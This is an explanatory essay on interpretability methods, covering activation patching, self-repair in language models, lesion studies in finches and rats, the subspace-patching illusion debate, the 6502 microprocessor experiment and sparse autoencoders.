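We could also patch in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and might get a different answer. If two heads can each produce "Paris" on their own, restoring either one brings "Paris" back, but disrupting only one changes nothing.

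### Choices that affect the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter. Many of their experiments gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already worked out a circuit for this task. In it, S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, and name mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it.

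Researchers can produce the contrasting run by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another normal sentence with the answer "John", or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the second "John". The two methods identified different sets of heads. In a larger model that was recalling facts, the most important MLP layers looked two to five times as important with noise as with swapped names.

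The noise seems to disrupt the circuit itself. In normal sentences, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

The choice of which tokens to change also matters. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

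Researchers can also miss a head because of how they measure its effect. Two heads in this circuit make the right answer less likely. After the name swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The researchers missed one of the two heads when they measured probabilities, but found it when they measured differences between scores, which have no lower limit.

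Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible, measuring score differences, and trying several tokens. Their tests covered models of up to six billion parameters, small by today's standards. Researchers also keep inventing other ways to intervene. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for instance, describes an experiment that keeps a head running but makes it attend equally to all the tokens available to it. A head might pass this test and fail one that replaces its output with zeros.

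### Silencing a brain area in finches and rats

Even a precise intervention can have misleading effects because the rest of the system reacts to it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from zebra finches, which learn a song. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing and receives signals from another area, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

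The researchers also silenced Nif temporarily with a drug in five birds. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs lost their normal structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the disruption was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. From this experiment alone, one would naturally have concluded that Nif holds part of the song.

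To study the first two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. The lesion was large enough in only four of 11 birds. In those four, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply, then recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song was normal again by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing had recovered by the third.

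The likely explanation is that HVC can produce the song by itself but is adapted to a certain amount of input. Without that input, many neurons fail to fire until they become more sensitive. A simulation of this process reproduced the interrupted songs and their recovery. Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and instructive if the behaviour depends on information or computation from the area. Nif seems to be permissive for the adult song.

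They found a similar pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Drug injections into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in five rats, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform it when first tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same contrast.

Recovery can also be misleading. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that muting many inhibitory neurons in HVC disrupted finches' songs for 30 to 90 days, and that some of HVC's activity remained abnormal after the songs returned. A bird that sings normally again may therefore be producing its song in a somewhat different way.

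Interpretability researchers don't have this last problem, because an artificial network's weights stay the same after an ablation. But its later layers still react to the change within the same run.

### Language models that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied these reactions in a seven-billion-parameter language model. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, the researchers ablated one layer's attention heads or MLP at a time, replacing the activations with ones from 15 other prompts.

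The researchers compared two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is how much the part's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score falls when researchers ablate the part and let all the later layers react. The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a part may also disrupt others that rely on it.

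Later layers were making up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and some MLPs that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. Together, these changes offset about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for a model called Pythia-1B. They define

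self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated and the prediction improved. This variation makes it hard to correct for self-repair by, say, multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers who only want to identify the heads in a circuit can often still do so, because a few heads matter far more than the rest.

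"Repair" may also be the wrong word for much of this. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later MLP always subtracts 70% of whatever the head added. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has made up for the other 0.7.

Such corrections are common even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers systematically reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added something similar. They caution that this effect may have a different cause, since the removal puts the model in an unusual state.

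Another source of self-repair is a step that most people ignore. Before calculating the final scores, a transformer divides the running total by its overall size. Here is a simplified example with two numbers, the first of which supports the right answer:

- With the head, the total is (6, 8). Its size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the answer's score is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.
- The head contributed (1, 3). Without it, the total is (5, 5) and its size is about 7.1, so the score is 5 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.7.

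Although the head supported the right answer, removing it raises the score because everything else is then scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It happens even when the removed head is in the last layer, where no later heads can compensate for the loss.

The reaction of other areas made Nif look more important for the finches' song than it is, whereas in language models the reaction often makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Researchers can measure the reaction in a language model by recording every later part with and without the ablation. They can also isolate the direct effect by holding the later parts at their original values. Otchy and colleagues could record from HVC, but they had no way to make all its neurons behave as if Nif were still active.

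### Activations that never normally occur

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 8 and 10. Setting it to zero removes the information in its variation, but also gives later units a value they never received during training. We may learn little from their response about how they normally work.

Replacing the activation with its average avoids this in some cases. But if a unit is always either 0 or 10, its average might be 5, which never occurs either. Researchers can instead use an activation from another input, which is at least a value the unit really takes, but it may still be inconsistent with the network's other activations. After a patch, one head may be signalling "Rome" while all the others are signalling "Paris", a combination that perhaps no sentence would produce.

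Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of replacement on one head, using the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The final rescaling amplified the remaining contributions on all of these tokens when they used zeros, on 99% when they used the average, and on 91% when they used activations from other text. They recommend avoiding zeros or freezing the rescaling during an ablation, though neither guarantees a natural state. McGrath and colleagues add that the effect depends a lot on which other prompt the replacement comes from, so researchers need to try quite a few prompts.

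### A dispute about patching directions

Many features correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so researchers often want to patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If h is the current activation, h′ is the one from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch along one direction can have exactly the expected effect even if the network does not normally use that direction. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number x to its output. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so x reaches the output through the third unit.

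Now let x be 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, and patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its part along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the current activation, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing the third unit. It uses the difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

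The researchers found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They tried to make the model choose the wrong name by patching between sentences with the same names in a different order, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In both sentences, John then gives something away. They searched for suitable directions using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the desired effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes this technique.

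The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model chose the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the average preference fell to zero.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
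| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that does not affect the output of the next set of weights. If the network sends its signal along that direction, removing the disconnected part should make no difference. Removing it made little difference in the running total, but most of the effect disappeared in the MLP. Patching the whole MLP should copy any signal the MLP carries, but it did not help at all. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP was an illusion created by the search.

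Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object, among other things, that the third unit in the small network also fails the test, even though everyone agrees it carries the signal. When they remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

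This objection depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version. If we stretch it back to length 1, as the formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the corrected test, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two in this network.

Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly that the three hidden units are only one way of describing the small network. If we rotate the axes, the "illusory" direction can become the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that doing the same in a real transformer would require mixing activations from different parts of the model.

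The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Wu and colleagues think nothing has been found if a patch produces the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, because their own studies often reach much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts usually contribute to an answer, so a part is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

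On balance, the results for the whole MLP favour Makelov and colleagues. The MLP may still contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would have exposed something real about its structure. But even then, the direction would not be a good explanation of how GPT-2 Small normally chooses a name.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether researchers should edit a fact where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could recall correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence and measured how well restoring the MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers brought back the right answer. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

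The location of a fact did not predict where an edit would work. In layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful when the fact seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME worked so well that there was little variation in editing success left to explain. On average, it achieved 99% of the possible change in layer 6 and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last. The method of locating facts is also open to doubt, because it relies on noise and restores several layers at once, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate how concentrated a fact is. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other ways of locating and editing facts. They found a clearer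 relationship between where a fact seemed to be stored and where editing worked when they changed the editing task to resemble the method for locating facts, but the choice of layer still mattered far more than the locating results.

One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can open up a path the model does not normally use, much like the patch that switched on the silent second unit. Every layer adds to the same running total, so many layers can push the answer towards a new city, whether or not they store the old one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact is stored. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that this should worry neuroscientists too, since they often assign a function to a brain area because stimulating or silencing it changes behaviour.

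### Causal relevance and causal role

A part is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it contributes to the computation, such as storing a name, comparing two numbers or keeping other units active. Nif is relevant to a finch's song, at least at first, but its role is not to store the song. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the possible roles in advance and looking for an intervention for which those roles predict different results.

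The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small provide a good example. In the sentence about Mary and John, where John gives away the milk, they might be signalling "avoid John" or "avoid the second name". Ablating them could not distinguish these possibilities, since the model would lose useful information either way. But patches from two other sentences could:

| Patch from a sentence with | If the signal is "avoid John" | If the signal is "avoid the second name" |
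|---|---|---|
| Anna and Tom, then Tom again | Less preference for Mary, because the signal is now "avoid Tom" | Still Mary |
| John and Mary, then John again | Still Mary | John, because the signal is now "avoid the first name" |

In the experiment in the second row, Makelov and colleagues patched the running total just after the S-inhibition heads, and the model chose the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. A signal that only identified John could not have caused this. The result fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the heads mostly signal a position.

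Researchers can also test where a signal goes by letting a head's changed output reach one later head while every other part of the network receives the original. If the S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers, changing only what the name movers receive from them should be enough to change the answer. Neuroscientists can sometimes silence the connection between two brain areas, but they can't replace its signal with one from another occasion while keeping the rest of the brain as it was.

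When parts are redundant, researchers need to intervene on several at once. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary problem, while damage to both causes a lasting one. In a language model, researchers can ablate a head together with the parts that compensate for it, then restore those parts one at a time to see which makes up for the loss. They can run each test on the same sentence and start from an undamaged copy of the model, whereas after a permanent lesion, starting again with an undamaged brain requires another animal.

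## The microprocessor experiment: full access with standard methods

Neuroscientists have never had complete data on a brain, so they cannot check whether their methods would explain a brain even with complete data. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, the computer scientist Eric Jonas describes this problem as circular, because researchers need the data to tell whether a method of analysis is useful, and need a method they trust to tell whether the data will be useful. One way out is to try the methods on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this with a simulated computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They knew every connection, could record every part and could change anything, much as interpretability researchers can with a neural network.

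### A radio and a chip

The idea goes back to Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), a humorous essay on how biologists would repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would obtain many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose removal stops the music, and name the long metal object at its end the Most Important Component. Another laboratory would find that some radios need a graphite object instead. The resulting catalogue would help repair a radio with one visibly burned-out part, but would be of little use if several parts were out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show how it is tuned.

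Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix the radio because engineers share a standard, quantitative notation, which lets them recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about a computer and concludes that neuroscience badly needs a shared theory of mechanisms. Both writers invented their scientists' findings, whereas Jonas and Kording ran the analyses.

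The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out from the images how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring calculates the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 GB of data per second. The "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

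### What there was to find

A transistor in this chip works as a switch. A few transistors make a gate, such as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. A few gates make a one-bit adder:

| First bit | Second bit | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eight slightly larger adders in a row, each also accepting the carry from its neighbour, can add whole numbers. The processor reads an instruction from memory, for example to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right registers and adders, and the processor moves on to the next instruction.

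Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards this description, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. The description does not mention Donkey Kong, because the game is a list of instructions that the chip reads from outside, and the same circuits run all three games.

### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording looked for groups of transistors with similar connections, using an algorithm they had developed for maps of brain wiring. In the part of the chip that contains three registers, the algorithm distinguished transistors that store a value, those that mostly invert a signal, and those that connect the registers to a shared data line. These groups match real functions, but they don't show how the chip adds two numbers or carries out an instruction. They also aren't different physical types, as a neuroscientist might assume, because the chip has only one type of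 transistor.

The researchers then lesioned every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does something very simple, perhaps as part of an adder, but a neuroscientist who found it might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Suppose a fault blocks the carry from the seventh bit to the eighth. This matters only when the lower seven bits add up to 128 or more. If Donkey Kong is the only game that does such a sum while starting up, it is the only game that fails.

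A lesion in this study left the transistor permanently on rather than removing it. A transistor that connects a register to the shared data line would then never disconnect, and might corrupt signals between other parts. Some of the 1,560 transistors may therefore have stopped every game because of the damage they did while stuck on. Ablating a unit by giving it a value it never normally takes creates a similar problem.

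### Tuning, correlations and averages

To compare transistors with neurons, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted how often each transistor had spiked recently against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more at a particular brightness, much like neurons in the visual system. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly connected with the pixel's brightness. The pattern probably arises because the game is at different stages when it draws bright and dark pixels. For example, if a program updates the score while the screen shows a dark sky, the transistors that do the addition will appear tuned to darkness.

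Pairwise correlations were also misleading. Among 64 transistors recorded while the chip ran Space Invaders, most pairs were very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But far more of them spiked together than would if they were independent. Neuroscientists often see the same combination in brain recordings.

The one-bit adder shows that bits can be strongly dependent even when the correlations between pairs of them are weak. If both input bits are random, the sum is 1 half of the time whether the first input is 0 or 1, so its correlation with that input is zero. The same is true of the second input. But the two inputs together determine the sum. If the three bits were independent, all of them would be 1 in an eighth of cases, but this never happens.

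Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, as brain scanners and larger electrodes do. The averages resembled real brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system keeps itself close to a tipping point, which is very unlikely for a 6502. The rhythms may reflect steps that the program repeats, but they are side effects and reveal little about the flow of information. An average can also miss the information entirely. In binary, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101, so a register holding either number has two bits switched on, and the average is the same.

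### Granger causality and factorisation

Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if the past of both predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. This method, too, can give a false result if an unrecorded source sends signals to both regions and they reach X before Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, but not for signals from outside them.

They applied it to averages from five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, a special register that holds results. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They could tell which findings were correct only because they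 knew the chip's wiring.

The last method used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the activity of each transistor by a weighted sum of a few shared patterns over time:

activity(t) ≈ w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + w₆h₆(t)

All transistors share the same patterns h but have different weights w, and neither the patterns nor the weights can contain negative numbers. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each pattern with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

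These matches are the study's most impressive result, although six patterns and 25 signals allow 150 comparisons, and the paper shows the ones that are easiest to interpret. The clock and the read-write signal are important in the chip, but the patterns leave out what the chip does with the numbers it reads. A weighted sum cannot describe even the sum bit of the one-bit adder. The second and third rows of the table require a weight of 1 for each input, so the last row would give 2 instead of 0.

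### Unlimited data and the wrong questions

Jonas and Kording blame part of the failure on the games. Every game uses the decoder, the registers and the adders constantly, so comparing two games doesn't isolate a single function. A program that only added numbers would have made the lesions much more informative. They did not write one because neuroscientists can't make an animal repeat a single operation.

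The other problem is that the methods produced lists of important transistors, correlated pairs and shared patterns, while an explanation of the chip has several levels, each built from the parts of the level below. The methods gave no way to find out which transistors make up a gate or which gates make up an adder.

Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not sufficient for understanding a system. The chip establishes at least the modest version of this claim, since one example is enough to show that someone can have all the data, apply the standard methods and still not understand the system. They also conclude, more ambitiously, that the same methods may fail on brains, however much data neuroscientists collect. That conclusion depends on the brain being at least as hard for these methods as the chip. Jonas and Kording think it is, because the chip is small and deterministic,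 has only one kind of transistor, and allows any experiment.

One can object that no good neuroscientist would use the methods so mechanically, and Jonas and Kording themselves call their use naive. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* contrasts the study with an experiment on larval zebrafish, in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron while the fish swam against a simulated current. They then destroyed small groups of neurons with similar activity, and in further experiments stimulated small groups to see which other neurons responded. Benster suggests doing the same on the chip by imposing voltages on one transistor, then a handful, then a whole circuit.

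This would probably work quite well. Four tests are enough to fill in the table for a one-bit adder, and a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, all of which a simulator could test. But the researchers would have to know which transistors belong to the circuit. If they chose half of an adder and some of the decoder, the results would make little sense. Benster accepts that nobody knows whether brains can be divided in this way.

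The range of behaviour was also very narrow. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so the chip mostly started the games. Jonas and Kording concede that many of its functions may therefore be missing from the six patterns. This objection is limited, because longer games would use more of the chip but would still use the decoder and the adders together.

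A more serious weakness is that Jonas and Kording already knew how the microprocessor worked and judged for themselves how close the methods came to explaining it. Despite the title, they did not give the data to neuroscientists unfamiliar with microprocessors to see what they would conclude. The study therefore shows what each method produces on its own, but offers less evidence of what a group of researchers might work out over several years by combining the methods and following up on surprises.

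Finally, brains are very different from designed hardware. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, while brains evolved. A neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and damage to a few neurons often changes behaviour only slightly, whereas a fault in the chip tends to stop the game altogether. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they see no reason why these differences should make the methods work better on a brain. They seem to be right at least about redundancy, which makes lesions harder to interpret.

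### What engineers can read from the wiring

Better methods exist for chips, so the failure of some methods does not show that every method would fail. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) review 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, in which researchers recover a chip's wiring and work out what it does, for instance to check for vulnerabilities or malicious circuits.

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) gives an example from a type of chip that customers configure after buying it. Designers build adders and counters in much the same way every time, so the researchers searched the unlabelled gates for carry chains, which are rows of gates that each pass a carry to the next. From a chain, they could work out which wires held the numbers and in what order. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes tools that automate this kind of search.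 The search is easier on these chips than on the 6502 because they have dedicated carry gates and the analysis doesn't start from bare transistors.

Karadağ and colleagues found that many of the field's analyses rest on idealised assumptions, and they could reproduce the key results for only seven of the 30 papers that had published their tools or data. Still, engineers can get from a complete wiring diagram to adders and registers, and Jonas and Kording had such a diagram. They needed to look for an adder rather than collect more data about the chip, and they admit that they could have searched for adders if their theory had told them that the chip contains some. They conclude that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

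Understanding the chip was concept-limited. Full access is very useful to people who already have the right concepts, but people who lack them may collect many true facts about single transistors and still not understand the chip. There is less reason for optimism about brains and trained networks, because reverse engineers know what to look for in a chip that other engineers designed, and nobody has a list of the standard components of a language model.

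Better statistics can also get more out of the same recordings. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) changed the chip's transistors one at a time and noted which others responded within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs showed an effect. They then trained a neural network to recognise such pairs from ordinary recordings of half the transistors. On the other half, it clearly outperformed Granger causality. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes the chip among the datasets for testing such methods.

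However, Wang and Kording's method has to learn from many pairs for which the answer is known, and neuroscientists have few of these. Interpretability researchers hardly need the method, because they can change a unit and see directly what it affects. The result is again a list of pairs, which doesn't identify any gates or adders.

### From the chip to trained networks

Some of the standard methods suit artificial neural networks better than they suit the chip, because a trained network stores what it has learned in its weights. The 6502 reads its games from an external cartridge, so a search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to fail. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to recognise 450 kinds of objects and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Ablating some of its units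 impaired the recognition of either faces or objects, but not both. The lesions revealed a specialisation here, probably because faces and objects match the network's division of labour better than three video games match a processor's.

Analyzing tuning has not worked as well. Grace Lindsay and colleagues found units in an image-trained network that responded only to certain objects, but when they traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites several other studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less than neuroscientists tend to assume, and was sometimes even associated with worse performance. The problem shown by the pixel-brightness result is therefore not limited to microprocessors.

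Lindsay proposes systematically testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, which are more like brains than a chip is because their units add up weighted inputs, work in parallel and learn their abilities. Not every method is suitable. Studying the noise that neurons share, for example, would require adding noise to the network first. Lindsay and David Bau later developed the proposal in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), calling such a test "much-needed" in the abstract.

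Lindsay would grade each method by its results, on four levels. At the first, nobody can interpret the results. At the second, they offer some intuition but don't suggest an experiment. At the third, they suggest one, and at the fourth, the experiment confirms their predictions. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method splits its activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. If the split is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Most of Jonas and Kording's results would probably be at the second or third level. For example, one could have tested the supposed Donkey Kong transistors by running more games, and many of them would presumably have proved necessary for other games too.

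When neuroscientists can't explain a result, they often point to a brain region they did not record or to a change in the animal's state. Full access to an artificial network rules out such excuses, and Lindsay expects researchers to learn from this that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

Jonas and Kording chose the chip because they knew how it works. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because people who know the answer may steer a method towards it, or develop methods that find only the kind of mechanism they expect. Without a known answer, however, success is harder to judge. Higher accuracy after removing the noise patterns would support the proposed explanation, but other explanations might well predict the same result.

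Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, cite the chip study as a warning and return to simulated systems with known explanations. For ten of these, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and some deliberately broken versions, then tested whether more than 30 measures could tell them apart. Measures that only compare outputs or look for correlations were unreliable. The reliable ones involved intervening on the system and checking that it responded as the explanation predicted. For an adder, this would mean changing the parts that represent one input so that they represent 3 instead of 2, and checking that the sum rises by 1. The researchers also had to change the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter.

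Interpretability researchers can run all of these tests on a network, and the measure Méloux and colleagues propose can give a stable result after as few as 30 interventions. But Méloux and colleagues worked out by hand which low-level variables correspond to which high-level ones. On a chip, such a measure might confirm that researchers have found the adder, but someone would first have to think of looking for one.

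## Choosing the units of description: neurons, features or parameters

A trained network has no list of standard components, so researchers have to decide what to count as a part before they can explain what the parts do. They have changed their minds repeatedly, even with full access to the networks they studied. Early work concentrated on neurons, much of the field had moved to features by 2023, and in 2026 several groups returned to neurons while another split up the weights.

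### Three features in two units

Many researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of description because so many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. A small example shows how superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, can produce such neurons.

Suppose a network has only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, and needs to keep track of three features of a text. It can give each feature its own direction, with angles of 120° between them:

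| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Academic citation | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Web request | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit detects a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. For a Korean text, the activations are 1 and 0. The later unit for Korean gets 1, while the units for citations and web requests get −0.5, which becomes 0. The network has distinguished three features with two units. But unit 1 reacts to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, so anyone who studied the units one at a time would call both polysemantic.

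The arrangement works badly when features occur together. A Korean text with a citation gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features are recovered at only half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and both activations are zero. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely coincide. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of them have more than one.

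*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic units without using superposition. Suppose two units store two features, one as (0.71, 0.71) and the other as (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but both units respond to both features because the directions don't line up with the units. Researchers could give each feature its own axis by rotating the axes, whereas with superposition they would have to look for more features than there are units. A network may also represent something in a way that doesn't correspond to any direction.

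### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the example, we chose the three directions ourselves. In a real network, researchers have to find them, and many use a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes a list of activations x and turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, most of which should be zero. It then uses f to produce x̂, an approximation of x:

f = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

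x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts the numbers in W, D, b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has a length of 1. In the standard version, the goal is to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

averaged over a very large number of recorded activations. The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second term penalises the use of features, and researchers choose λ to set the size of this penalty.

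In the two-unit network, a citation gives activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with the three directions from the table can describe this with one feature at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary whose directions are "unit 1 up", "unit 1 down" and so on needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the directions the network uses.

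However, the loss also shapes the dictionary in ways that have nothing to do with the network. If λ is 0.1, the best strength for the citation feature is 0.95 instead of 1, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes. A more serious problem arises if a network stores "French" and "legal" as separate features at right angles. If the dictionary has one entry for each, a text with both features has a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "French legal text", halfway between the two, needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. If such texts are common and the dictionary has room, training may well add the combined entry, even though the network handles language and subject separately.

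Arora and colleagues mention a related problem called feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. They also point out that the dictionary never approximates an activation perfectly, and the part it misses may have no interpretation. Finding features that look sensible is not enough either, since sparse autoencoders can find them even in networks with random weights.

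The features also depend on chance, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders with different seeds learn different features from the same data.

For example, if the activations of two units are spread evenly in all directions around zero, one dictionary might describe them with a horizontal and a vertical axis, and another with two diagonal axes. Each dictionary would have separate entries for the positive and negative directions along its axes. The two would be equally accurate and, on average, equally sparse, but they would have no direction in common.

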